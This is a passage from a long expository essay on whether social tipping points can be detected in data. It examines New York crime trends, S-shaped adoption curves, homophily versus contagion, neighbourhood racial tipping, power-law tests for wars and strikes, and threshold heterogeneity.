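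Different crimes have also moved in different directions, which a single switch from a disorderly city to an orderly one does not explain. Between 2008 and 2025, murders fell by 41 percent, while recorded felony assaults rose by 83 percent and ended above their 1998 level. The NYPD (2026) attributes the latest rise in assaults largely to domestic violence and attacks on public employees.

### What Gladwell took back

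In his 2024 talk, Gladwell withdrew his explanation of the 1990s fall in crime. A federal judge had ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) that the way police stopped and searched people on the street was unconstitutional. Police made about 700,000 stops in 2011 and fewer than 50,000 a year after the ruling. Gladwell, like the police and the judge, expected crime to rise. It fell instead, and he now credits more selective policing. He said he had been wrong to tell the story "like the story was over".

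Gladwell's test also has problems. Stopping and searching people is different from repairing windows or arresting fare-dodgers, and Kelling (2015), in *Don't Blame My 'Broken Windows' Theory For Poor Policing*, complained that people had misunderstood his theory. Murders fell by 67 percent between 1993 and 1998 but by only 5 percent between 2013 and 2019, although Gladwell calls the later fall in crime even more dramatic than the first. The steeper recent drop, from 515 murders to 335, came between 2011 and 2013, mostly before the August 2013 ruling, though police were already making fewer stops.

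Gladwell withdrew his claim about policing, but not his claim that crime had spread and collapsed like an epidemic. The end of mass stops cannot settle whether it had, because crime should have stayed low afterward if New York had tipped into a lasting state of low crime, but also if the stops had never made much difference.

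## Can the shape of the data show that a population tipped?

The fall in New York's murders is a single trend in one city, but researchers often have richer data, such as the month in which each doctor first prescribed a drug, or the racial mix of thousands of neighbourhoods. They have taken three patterns in such data as signs of tipping: adoption that follows an S-shaped curve, adopters who cluster among friends, and a sudden break in a trend. All three can appear without tipping, although the sudden break is the hardest to explain in other ways.

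### S-curves without influence

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) point out in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that a steadily falling price is enough to produce an S-curve. Suppose a gadget's price drops by $100 a year, and each person buys it once the price reaches the most they are willing to pay. If these limits follow a bell curve with an average of $300 and a standard deviation of $100, the total number of buyers will follow an S-curve over time.

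| Year | Price | Share who own one | New owners that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | $400 | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | $300 | 50.0% | 34.1% |
| 4 | $200 | 84.1% | 34.1% |
| 5 | $100 | 97.7% | 13.6% |

Nobody in this example pays attention to what others buy. Ownership still rose from 16 to 50 percent in the third year, and someone who saw only the ownership figures might think the gadget tipped then.

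The economist H. Peyton Young looked for finer features of the adoption curve that might reveal the mechanism. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009), he works out what each mechanism implies when people differ in almost any way. If people act independently and each person's monthly chance of adopting stays constant, adoption is fastest at the start and then slows, because the keenest people adopt first and fewer people remain. This never produces an S-curve. The gadget is an exception because its falling price raises each person's chance of buying over time.

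If adoption spreads by contact with adopters or through advertising, Young proves that the following ratio must fall throughout, where p is the share who have adopted:

(rate of new adoption) / [p(1 − p)]

If adoption spreads through contact and everyone mixes at random, the rate of new adoption is proportional to how often adopters and non-adopters meet, so adoption can't speed up once half the population has adopted. If each person instead adopts once the share of adopters reaches their own threshold, the rate is proportional to F(p) − p, the gap between the share willing to adopt and the share p who already have. Adoption can then keep accelerating well past the halfway mark, and early growth can be faster than exponential.

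A curve that accelerates past the halfway mark therefore rules out simple contagion, but it does not show that the threshold model is correct. Suppose people decide alone, each buying once the price falls to their limit, and the limits are skewed as incomes are, with many modest ones and a few very high ones. If the logarithm of the limit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the price falls at a constant rate, sales keep accelerating until 69 percent of people have bought. Growth is also faster than exponential until about one person in eight has bought. Both features also match the threshold model.

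A curve that never accelerates doesn't rule out thresholds either. In one of Young's examples, people have thresholds, but adoption slows from the beginning and stalls at 50 percent. Curve shapes are more useful when researchers can check them against other evidence. *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* examines when radio stations began playing 534 pop singles. Stations that copy one another usually produce an S-curve, whereas payola (bribing stations to play a song) produces a curve that is steepest at the start. The researchers tested this rule on songs with a documented history of payola. Young likewise says his own method is no substitute for good data on individuals.

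### The doctors and the salesmen

Data on individuals can also mislead. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied when doctors in four small Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, a new antibiotic. The study became a standard example of an innovation spreading from colleague to colleague. It did not measure advertising, although it had begun as a study of advertising for the drug company Pfizer.

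Van den Bulte and Lilien report that Lederle, the drug's first seller, promoted it heavily. The company's first-year budget allowed for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States, and its salesmen also visited doctors. They counted the pages of antibiotic advertising in three medical journals and added the counts to the original data. The resulting dataset covered 121 doctors over 17 months. Without the advertising figures, the odds of adopting the drug were two to three times as high for doctors whose colleagues had all adopted it as for doctors with no colleagues who had, on all four measures of exposure to colleagues. With the advertising figures included, none of the four effects was statistically significant, while Lederle's advertising had a clear effect.

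Their analysis shows that the original data cannot establish contagion, but it is weaker evidence that there was none. The advertising figure is the same for every doctor in a given month and rose along with the number of adopters, so the effects of advertising and contagion are hard to separate. One of the four contagion estimates stayed positive, at nearly half its former size. By the doctors' own accounts, salesmen were the original source of information for 57 percent of them and colleagues for only 7 percent, but colleagues were the most common final source before adoption, at 28 percent. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that strong advertising could hide a weaker effect of persuasion by colleagues. A later reanalysis, which allowed for conditions shared by doctors in the same city and month, concluded that the doctors' networks did contribute to adoption.

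### Friends who were already alike

Adopters also cluster because similar people become friends, a tendency called homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both gain weight, though neither has influenced the other. Friends also share surroundings, so a new restaurant near their homes could affect both.

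A hidden trait can produce a strong pattern by itself. Suppose half of a town loves gadgets, and 80 percent of friendships join two people of the same type. Gadget lovers have a 60 percent chance of adopting a new phone and everyone else has a 10 percent chance, whatever their friends do. Then 46 percent of people whose friend has adopted will adopt too, compared with 29 percent of people whose friend has not.

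Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that researchers generally cannot use observational data alone to separate a friend's influence from the similarity between friends. A friend's past behaviour is evidence of their hidden traits. Friends tend to have similar traits, and your traits help predict what you will do next. Your behaviour therefore statistically depends on your friend's earlier behaviour even if your friend has no effect on you. Knowing who acted first does not remove this link, and neither does a larger sample. With observational data, researchers can solve the problem only by making strong assumptions or by measuring every trait that affects both friendship and behaviour well enough to remove the link. An experiment that assigns the friend's behaviour at random avoids the problem.

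Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, found that earlier methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700 percent, giving estimates four to eight times the corrected figures. They followed the adoption of a mobile service among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network, and matched people who had an adopting friend with people who had none but were otherwise similar on 46 characteristics. If an estimated response slope of 1.2, which would imply tipping, were inflated by the same factor, the true slope would be between 0.15 and 0.3. Even the corrected figures may be too high because, as Shalizi and Thomas note, matching on measured traits does not remove the effects of unmeasured ones from the estimate of influence.

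The best-known dispute of this kind is about body weight. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler's *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (2007) used records of 12,067 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health survey in Massachusetts. A person's chance of becoming obese was 57 percent higher if a friend had become obese in the same period. Immediate neighbours had no such effect, which counts against a local cause such as a new restaurant. The effect appeared when the person at risk had named the other as a friend, but not when only the other had named them. Shared surroundings should affect both equally, so Christakis and Fowler took this asymmetry as a sign of influence.

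Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with homophily and no influence, and found the same kind of asymmetry. This asymmetry can arise if people named as friends differ in some hidden trait from those who name them, and the trait affects behaviour more strongly at some levels than at others. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher tried similar methods on American teenagers in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (2008). All three appeared to spread between friends until the researchers adjusted for shared surroundings.

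Christakis and Fowler replied in *Social contagion theory* (2013). They conceded that the available methods have known and often unavoidable limitations, but pointed to similar patterns in other data and to experiments in which behaviour spread. In 2011, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele had calculated how strong the effect of a hidden trait would have to be to explain away their results. He judged the findings on obesity and smoking reasonably robust, and those on happiness and loneliness less so. Some influence on weight is therefore plausible, but its size remains uncertain.

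Even the full 57 percent would be far from a tipping point. If 10 percent of people would otherwise become obese in a given period, a 57 percent increase adds 5.7 percentage points. A newly obese person would need about 18 friends, each with that added risk, to cause one more case on average.

### A break in the neighbourhood figures

A sudden break is better evidence, because most ordinary causes work gradually. Economists have tested for a "tip point" most carefully in neighbourhood racial change, the subject for which Grodzins coined the term. According to Krueger and colleagues, early attempts found no universal or predictable tipping share.

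In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for a separate threshold in each city. They applied a method called regression discontinuity to data from 1970 to 2000 on census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. For example, tracts in a city that begin a decade with minority shares of 11 and 13 percent should be alike in most other ways, so a large gap in how many white residents they later gain or lose would suggest that something changes at a threshold of 12 percent.

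Nobody knew the thresholds beforehand, and searching noisy data for the best-fitting threshold will produce one even if there is no real threshold. Card and his colleagues therefore used two-thirds of the census tracts to find each city's threshold and tested for a break there in the remaining third. Most cities had a break, typically at a minority share of between 5 and 20 percent. Thresholds were higher where white residents held more tolerant views, as Schelling's account would predict.

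House prices and rents showed little sign of a break. This is surprising if white buyers suddenly lost interest in an area, unless other buyers replaced them at about the same price. A break could also come from an institution that reacts to the racial mix, for example if estate agents steer white buyers away from an area once its minority share passes a certain level. That would still be a threshold, but it would not show that residents were reacting to one another. The census is also taken only every ten years, so it cannot distinguish a tract that lost its white residents within eighteen months from one that lost them steadily over a decade. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that raises the general problem that whether a tipping point appears can depend on the time window.

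William Easterly reached the opposite conclusion from tract data for the same three decades. In *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009), he reports that white residents left initially very white neighbourhoods at a higher rate than they left mixed ones. In Schelling's model, nearly all-white areas should be stable and mixed areas should tip.

The two results conflict less than they seem. A tract just past a threshold of 10 percent minority residents is still almost 90 percent white, so Card and his colleagues would expect some of the heavy losses from very white areas. In a companion paper, *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?*, they found that tracts below the threshold attracted both white and minority residents. Such one-way tipping allows for stable mixed neighbourhoods. Easterly's evidence is strong against the textbook version, in which every mixed area moves to one extreme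 or the other, but weaker against a local break at the threshold.

Peter Blair estimates in *Outside Options (Now) More Important than Race in Explaining Tipping Points in US Neighborhoods* (2017) that the typical tract's tipping point rose from about 15 percent in 1970 to 42 percent in 2010. Krueger and colleagues report that over the same period tipping became less closely associated with racial attitudes and more closely associated with the housing available elsewhere. If so, the early and late breaks may have different causes even though they look alike in the data.

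### How often thresholds turn up in nature

Nobody has counted how often social changes involve tipping. Ecologists have come closest to such a count for nature. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020), Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues combined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental pressures on natural communities. They rarely detected a level of pressure above which the effects became disproportionately large or variable. Effects mostly grew steadily as pressure increased.

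A threshold that researchers cannot detect may still exist. Hillebrand and his colleagues simulated data with built-in thresholds and found that even a little variation in the responses was enough to hide them. Pooling many communities makes thresholds even harder to detect, because each community may have its own at a different level. Hillebrand and his colleagues also concluded that researchers are unlikely to be able to define safe limits for ecosystems. Steven Lade and colleagues disagreed in 2021, arguing that measured relations between pressure and response can still help to set such limits.

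Even the usual example of persistence, a shallow lake that turns murky and stays murky, is disputed. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which algae increased in proportion to nutrients over multi-year periods, with no sign of two separate states.

These findings are a reason not to assume a threshold in any particular case, but they do not show how likely a society is to tip. People, unlike plants and plankton, pass laws and try to guess what their neighbours will do, and either activity could create or remove a threshold.

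### Evidence that would identify tipping

According to Perera and colleagues, recent guidelines for case studies of tipping points call for evidence of the feedback itself, not only of fast change. It is just as important to show how strong the feedback is. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* reports that both marketing and contagion affected whether doctors in Manhattan adopted a new drug, with a social multiplier of about 11 percent. If this means that contagion added 11 percent to the direct effect of marketing, the response slope was about 0.1, but tipping requires a slope above 1. A single average could still miss a steep stretch of the adoption curve, so researchers would need to measure the slope at several levels of adoption, ideally by randomly choosing whose friends adopt.

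Two lasting states under the same conditions would be even stronger evidence. Krueger and colleagues describe regions with intermediate rainfall where both forest and savannah can persist. Grass feeds fires that kill young trees, while a closed canopy shades out the grass. Ecologists still dispute the evidence, partly because the places may differ in other ways, such as their soil. The best way to address this problem is to change the conditions of a single system and then restore them. Suppose the gadget in the price table were a monthly subscription, and the seller cut the price from $500 to $200 and later raised it back. The share of subscribers should fall from 84 percent back to about 2 percent if people decide independently, but most should stay if the group has tipped.

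Researchers need to test a threshold on data they did not use to estimate it. Card and his colleagues did this with other tracts from the same city and decade. A harder test would use one decade's thresholds to predict which neighbourhoods will lose their white residents in the next. If Blair is right that the typical threshold nearly tripled in forty years, researchers would also have to predict how far each threshold will move.

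## Do heavy-tailed event sizes show that society is near a critical point?

Some researchers look for signs of tipping in the sizes of events, regardless of their timing. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted deadly conflicts from 1820 to 1945, both domestic and international, by the number of people killed. He counted 188 with about 1,000 deaths, 63 with about 10,000, 24 with about 100,000, 5 with about a million, and 2 (the world wars) with about 10 million. Sizes like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Strikes and online cascades show similar patterns. One interpretation, drawn from a physical theory about sandpiles, is that a society with such patterns is always poised for upheaval, so any small disturbance might set off a large one.

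### The sandpile

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed the theory of self-organized criticality in 1987. In their best-known model, a computer drops grains of sand one at a time onto the squares of a grid. A square that reaches four grains topples, passing one to each of its four neighbours. If a neighbour then has four grains, it topples too. Grains that cross the edge leave the grid. The next grain falls only after the toppling has stopped. Most grains disturb little or nothing, but occasionally one sets off an avalanche across much of the grid.

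The pile stays in this state without anyone adjusting it. Sand builds up when few squares are close to toppling, because avalanches stop early, and drains away when many are, because avalanches reach the edge. The pile settles where each toppling causes about one more on average, much like a group whose response slope is close to 1. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) quotes the original description of such states as "barely stable".

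The sizes of the avalanches roughly follow a power law, in which the number of events larger than x is proportional to

x^−b

If b is 1, events larger than 20 are half as common as those larger than 10, and events larger than 2,000 are half as common as those larger than 1,000. Large avalanches need no special cause, since the same falling grains and toppling rule produce avalanches of every size. If wars work this way, the First World War may not have had the exceptional cause that some historians look for.

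### Wars and strikes

The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman applied the theory to wars between states. A presentation by Cederman (2008) gives the line he fitted to the wars of 1820 to 1997, where P is the share of wars with more than s deaths and the logarithms are to base 10:

log P = 1.27 − 0.41 log s

Under this power law, about 6 percent of wars kill more than a million people and 2.5 percent kill more than ten million. To explain the pattern, *Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman 2003) simulated a world of states that conquer one another. A conquest strengthens the victor and upsets the balance of power around it, which can prompt further attacks. The simulated wars also followed a power law, but this result depended on technological change, which altered when states chose to fight.

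The simulation shows that chain reactions between states could produce Richardson's pattern, but not that they did. In an earlier draft, *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (2001), Cederman warned that a power law does not guarantee self-organized criticality. He also wrote that his main purpose was to generate the pattern at all, and that he had not tested its robustness extensively.

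In *Strikes as Forest Fires* (2005), the sociologist Michael Biggs found similar patterns in strikes. For 341 strikes in Chicago from 1881 to 1886, the largest involving 301 firms, he estimated b at 0.92. When he grouped strikes that began on consecutive days into 163 waves, b was 0.75. Most waves contained a single strike, but the wave of early May 1886 combined 115 strikes at 714 firms. For strikes in Paris in the 1890s that had spread beyond one firm, b was 0.62.

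Under a power law, an event has the same chance of doubling in size, 2^−b, however large it already is. For Chicago strikes this chance was 53 percent, so a strike at one firm had a 53 percent chance of reaching a second. The chance of reaching one more firm was 92 percent for a strike at ten firms and 99 percent for a strike at 100. Biggs took this rising chance as evidence of positive feedback, because workers who see others strike have more reason to hope for success and less reason to fear dismissal.

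Biggs thought self-organized criticality less useful to social scientists than particular models, and used one in which trees slowly fill a grid and lightning occasionally burns a connected patch. The fires also follow a power law, but the exponent b was only 0.13. A fire in the model has a 91 percent chance of doubling in size, so the model produces far too many large events to match the strikes. The great strike wave of 1886 also had a cause besides one group of workers inspiring the next. In 1884 a small federation of unions had named 1 May 1886 as the day on which the eight-hour working day should begin. Biggs argued that the federation was too weak to explain the response, but a shared date would bunch strikes together even among workers who paid no attention to one another.

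### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Cederman and Biggs both plotted the share or number of events above each size on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line with slope −b. Many other distributions also look nearly straight on such a plot. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three plots looked roughly straight.

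A high R², the share of variation that a fitted line explains, doesn't prove that event sizes follow a power law, because the number of events above a given size can only fall as that size increases. Biggs knew this and ran a better test by simulating samples of 341 strikes from the fitted power law. In 95 percent of the samples, between 162 and 199 strikes involved two or more firms, but only about 130 (38 percent) did in the real data. Biggs concluded that strikes had difficulty spreading beyond the first firm, and that the power law better described strikes involving at least five firms.

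Fitting a straight line can also give the wrong slope. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent, α, of 2.5. (This exponent describes how often events of a given size occur, and equals b + 1.) A line fitted to an ordinary histogram gave an α of 1.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. Lines fitted to cumulative plots, which Cederman and Biggs used, came much closer to 2.5.

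### Fitting and testing a power law

Clauset and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure. A power law usually describes only the larger events, so the first step is to choose a lower cut-off, xmin. For each possible cut-off, the researcher fits a power law to the events above it and finds the widest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. The researcher then picks the cut-off with the smallest such gap.

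The next step is to estimate the exponent from the n events at or above the cut-off:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x/xmin)

Suppose six events have sizes 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 20, and xmin is 1. Their natural logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10, 1.61 and 3.00, which add up to 6.98. The estimated exponent is 1 + 6/6.98, or 1.86. Without the largest event, the logarithms add up to 3.99 and the estimate is 1 + 5/3.99, or 2.25.

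That one event changes the forecast a great deal. About one event in 52 should be larger than 100 if α is 1.86, but only about one in 320 if α is 2.25. A power law has a finite average only if α is above 2, so the first distribution doesn't have one. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations for a reliable estimate of α, and found that a good estimate of the cut-off could take about 1,000 observations above it.

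The formula gives an exponent for any data, even data that do not follow a power law, so the researcher must also test the fit. A computer generates a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refits each one and records the widest gap between the data and the fit. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a wider gap than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value is weak support for a power law when there are few observations. With 100 or fewer, the test could not reliably reject a power law even when the data came from an exponential distribution.

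Finally, the researcher compares the power law with rivals such as the lognormal by calculating how probable the observed data are under each. A second p-value is used to judge whether the difference is too large to be chance. If this value is above 0.1, the researcher cannot tell from the data which distribution fits better.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. These are six of them:

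| Data | Events above cut-off | α | p for the fit | p for the comparison with the lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–1980 | 70 | 1.7 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 547 | 2.4 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| US city populations | 580 | 2.37 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Bestselling books in the US | 139 | 3.7 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fortunes of the richest Americans | 302 | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 1.95 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

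The power law passed the test of fit for 17 of the 24 data sets. But the tests ruled out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of files downloaded from the web, and the power law did not fit that one either. Clauset and colleagues considered the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies, and even there its advantage over the lognormal was not statistically significant. For wars, the lognormal fitted slightly better, but not by enough to choose it over the power law.

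Earthquakes and forest fires, two standard illustrations of self-organized criticality, were among the seven failures. A power law with a cut-off, which makes the very largest events rarer, fitted both much better. This doesn't refute the theory, because an avalanche on a real pile cannot be larger than the pile.

In *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012), Stumpf and Porter wrote that most reported power laws lack statistical support and that the overwhelming majority had failed statistical testing. Robin Hanson objected in *Rah Power Laws*, on Overcoming Bias, that most of the data sets had passed in the study they cited, by Clauset and colleagues. Hanson is right that most did not fail, but passing only means that a power law remains possible. Stumpf and Porter's scepticism is justified on the stricter question of whether the data favour a power law over rival distributions.

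The choice of distribution matters most for events larger than any on record. Suppose a power law and a lognormal both put the chance of an event larger than 10 at one in 10, and of one larger than 100 at one in 100. The power law then puts the chance of an event larger than 10,000 at one in 10,000, while the lognormal puts it at about one in 200,000. Shalizi made the same point on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth (2012), about forecasts of catastrophe from solar flares, which depend on the tail having an exact shape that the data only weakly support.

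### Other causes of power laws

Even a perfect power law would not show what caused it. Imagine a country where each town has a one-in-three chance of doubling in size every decade and a two-in-three chance of halving, except that towns of size 1, the smallest size, stay the same instead of halving. In the long run, half of the towns have size 1, a quarter have size 2, an eighth have size 4, and so on. The share of towns of at least size x is then 1/x for each of these sizes, which is a power law with b equal to 1. It arises even though no town influences another and there is no critical size at which growth takes off.

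A mixture of ordinary processes can also look like growing momentum. Suppose 90 percent of strikes have a fixed 50 percent chance of spreading to each further firm, while the other 10 percent, perhaps because a large union organises them, have a fixed 95 percent chance. On average, a strike at one firm has a 55 percent chance of reaching a second, but a strike that has reached ten firms has a 94 percent chance of reaching an eleventh. The chance rises because nearly all the strikes that get that far belong to the 95 percent group. These figures are close to the 53 and 92 percent that Biggs calculated for Chicago, although no strike in the example gains momentum as it grows. A mixture with a suitable range of chances, rather than just two, can also produce a power-law tail.

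Biggs tested one alternative explanation, that strikes spread to every firm in a trade and so their sizes reflected the sizes of Chicago's trades. He rejected it because the number of firms in each of 247 trades followed a lognormal distribution rather than a power law. But he judged both fits by R², and the work of Clauset and colleagues suggests that a few hundred observations are rarely enough to distinguish a lognormal distribution from a power law.

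The size of an event can also depend on the size of its cause. The size of the largest online cascades mostly reflects the size of the largest broadcast. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* covers the sizes of lunar craters, which depend heavily on the sizes of the rocks that made them. The heavy-tailed distribution of crater sizes is therefore not evidence that the Moon is close to a tipping point.

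### Critical and abrupt are different

Physicists and tipping-point researchers use the word "critical" differently. In research on tipping points, a "critical transition" usually means an abrupt jump. Krueger and colleagues explain that critical transitions in physics are often gradual. As iron cools through a certain temperature, its magnetism grows continuously from zero, although the metal is extremely sensitive to outside influences near that point. Water freezes abruptly, but without this kind of criticality.

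The adoption curve shows why high sensitivity need not produce a jump. Suppose the curve's slope is exactly 1 at the resting point and falls symmetrically on either side. If the group moves a small distance x from the resting point, the number willing to adopt falls short of what is needed to hold it there by about cx³, where c is a constant. A steady push of size b (a push here, not the exponent above) must make up this shortfall, so the group settles where

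x = (b/c)^(1/3)

If a push of 0.1 points moves the group by 5 points, a push eight times as large moves it by only 10. The first small push has a very large effect, but each further increase adds less. When the push ends, the group drifts back because there is no second resting point.

The sandpile never changes state permanently either. After a large avalanche, it keeps gathering sand and producing small and large avalanches in the same proportions as before. A society like this would have frequent upheavals without tipping in the strict sense. Clauset (2020) points out that Richardson's model of war is stationary, meaning the rules generating new wars do not change over time. If that is true, the world did not tip into lasting peace after 1945. Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since then would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before researchers could distinguish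 it from a long run of luck.

### Are social networks scale-free?

A related dispute concerns the number of ties people have. Physicists call a network scale-free if these numbers follow a power law, so that a few hubs have far more ties than everyone else. Krueger and colleagues note that in many kinds of network, including some with very large hubs, the epidemic threshold vanishes as the network grows, so even a weakly infectious disease can persist. A heavy tail in the number of ties can therefore remove a threshold rather than indicate that one exists.

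In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks from many fields. They found no direct or indirect evidence of scale-free structure in 43 percent of the data sets, and strong evidence in only a few. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied that the test was too strict because it required a nearly pure power law above the cut-off. When they allowed for deviations among the less connected members, they found scale-free networks were not rare.

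*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) supports their side with a method from physics. The method uses smaller samples of each network to check whether the distribution changes with sample size as it should if the full network is scale-free. Many of the networks passed. Petter Holme suggested in 2019 that much of the disagreement would disappear if researchers adjusted their terminology. He has a point, since a real network can depart from a pure power law and still resemble one in its tail. For predicting whether a rumour will spread, the number of large hubs matters more than which definition the network meets.

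### Recent tests

Some researchers still readily infer criticality from power laws. *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (2025), a study of air traffic, states that catastrophic failures are often "structural features of systems operating near critical thresholds". Its list of phenomena with power-law event sizes includes financial markets and economic cycles, as well as earthquakes and wildfires.

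*Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026) is more careful. It treats government debt crises as avalanches that spread between countries, and it compares power laws with lognormals. Because an avalanche can include at most the 11 countries in the sample, the study claims only patterns consistent with criticality in a small system. A rise in American interest rates could also put several governments under stress at once, without a crisis spreading between them.

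The evidence for criticality is stronger in fish schools than in most societies. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) reviews experiments on sudden turns that spread through schools of 8 to 50 fish. The sizes and durations of these avalanches both have power-law tails, with similar exponents in schools of different sizes. Avalanches of different durations also rise and fall in the same way once rescaled, which is less likely to happen by chance than a power-law tail. The review describes these findings as necessary conditions for criticality, so they do not prove it.

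*Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) argues that researchers must also find the tendency that returns a system to its critical state. In the sandpile, this is the balance between the sand that falls onto the pile and the sand that leaves it. For wars, researchers would need to measure a tension between states that builds up during quiet periods, falls after large wars and settles at the level where one conflict sets off about one more. Neither Richardson's counts nor Cederman's fitted line measures such a tension.

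### When averages mislead

Very large events make averages unreliable, whatever their cause. If every conflict in Richardson's list had the round number of deaths for its category, the average would be about 100,000 deaths, although two-thirds of the conflicts killed about 1,000 people each. The two world wars would account for 71 percent of all deaths, and leaving them out would cut the average to about 29,000.

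The imaginary towns have the same problem, although they have no threshold. Half of them have size 1 and contribute 0.5 to the average. The quarter with size 2 also contribute 0.5, as do the eighth with size 4, and so on without end. The average would typically be around 5 in a survey of 1,000 towns and around 10 in a survey of a million, because larger surveys include larger towns. Someone who had studied Chicago's strikes only up to the end of 1885 would likewise have badly underestimated how large a strike wave could become.

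## When do many separate switches add up to a smooth response?

Every square of the sandpile topples at four grains, but people differ widely in how much it takes to make them act. These differences, which researchers call heterogeneity, can make a large group respond smoothly even though each member switches abruptly.

Suppose 10,000 people drive to work in a city centre, and each will switch to the bus when parking costs more than a personal limit. If everyone's limit is $15 a day, raising the charge from $10 to $14 changes nothing, but raising it from $14 to $16 makes all of them switch. If the limits are spread evenly between $5 and $25, each extra dollar in that range makes 500 drivers switch, so the total response is proportional to the increase even though every driver has a sharp threshold. If the limits follow a bell curve, an extra dollar moves more drivers at some prices than at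 others, but doubling a small increase still roughly doubles its effect.

### Shops and factories

A shop that has to reprint its menus or labels may leave a price alone for months and then raise it by a large amount. Economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Spulber showed in *Menu Costs and the Neutrality of Money* (1987) that even when individual shops change prices this way, average prices can still keep pace exactly with growth in the money supply.

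Suppose each of 1,000 shops waits until its price is 10 percent below the level its owner wants, then raises it by the full 10 percent. The gaps between actual and wanted prices are spread evenly from zero to 10 percent. If the money supply grows by 1 percent, every owner wants a price 1 percent higher, which brings 100 shops to the 10 percent limit. Those 100 raise their prices by 10 percent and the other 900 do nothing, so the average price rises by 1 percent. The 100 shops' gaps return to near zero while the other gaps have each grown by 1 percentage point, so the gaps are as evenly spread as before and the next 1 percent of money growth has the same effect.

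The result depends on that even spread. If half the shops were 9.5 percent behind, the same 1 percent growth in money would push 550 shops over their limit and raise the average price by 5.5 percent. Caplin and Spulber also assumed that the money supply never shrinks. *Dynamic (S,s) Economies* (1991), by Ricardo Caballero and Eduardo Engel, examines how firms become spread out. Each firm has its own luck, and firms differ in how long they wait, so a group that starts bunched together tends to spread out.

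Many separate switches do not always add up to a smooth response. In *Explaining Investment Dynamics in U.S. Manufacturing* (1999), Caballero and Engel studied factories, which tend to buy machinery in bursts. In their model, a firm becomes more likely to invest as the gap grows between the equipment it has and the equipment it wants. Total investment responds sluggishly in normal times, but a run of large shocks can leave many firms with wide gaps at once, and investment then responds strongly. This model fitted American data better than models with a constant response. Disproportionate responses can therefore occur even when no firm is copying another, and they pass once the firms have caught up.

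### Adding social influence

Now suppose that people respond to one another, and that their individual thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5. The typical person adopts once half the group has. If a share r has already adopted, the share willing to adopt is

F(r) = Φ((r − 0.5)/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the thresholds and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Half the thresholds are below 0.5, so 50 percent adoption is always a resting point. The adoption curve is steepest there, with a response slope of 0.399/σ, because a standard bell curve is 0.399 high at its peak. The slope exceeds 1 only if σ is below 0.399. If thresholds vary more than that, the curve crosses the diagonal once and the group has no tipping point.

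In a very mixed group, with σ at 1.0, about 31 percent of members have thresholds below zero and adopt regardless of what others do, while another 31 percent never adopt. The slope at the middle is 0.4. A campaign that lowers everybody's threshold by one point adds 0.4 points of adoption directly, and the usual multiplier raises this to 0.66. With σ at 0.5, the slope is 0.8 and the same campaign adds about 3.9 points. A campaign twice as strong adds 1.33 points in the first group and 7.7 in the second. Both responses are proportional to the campaign's strength, though influence makes the second about six times as large.

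With σ at 0.2, the group has two stable states, at 0.7 and 99.3 percent adoption, and the resting point at 50 percent is now unstable. A group that starts at 49 percent falls to 0.7 percent, while one that starts at 51 percent rises to 99.3 percent. Groups that start at 10 and 40 percent both end up at 0.7 percent. As Watts and Dodds point out about Granovetter's model, small differences change the outcome near the unstable point, but elsewhere even large differences do not.

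The table shows what happens if this group starts in its low state and a campaign gradually lowers the average threshold.

| Average threshold | Share who adopt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 49% | 0.8% |
| 45% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 3.3% |
| 37% | 6.1% |
| 36% | 8.3% |
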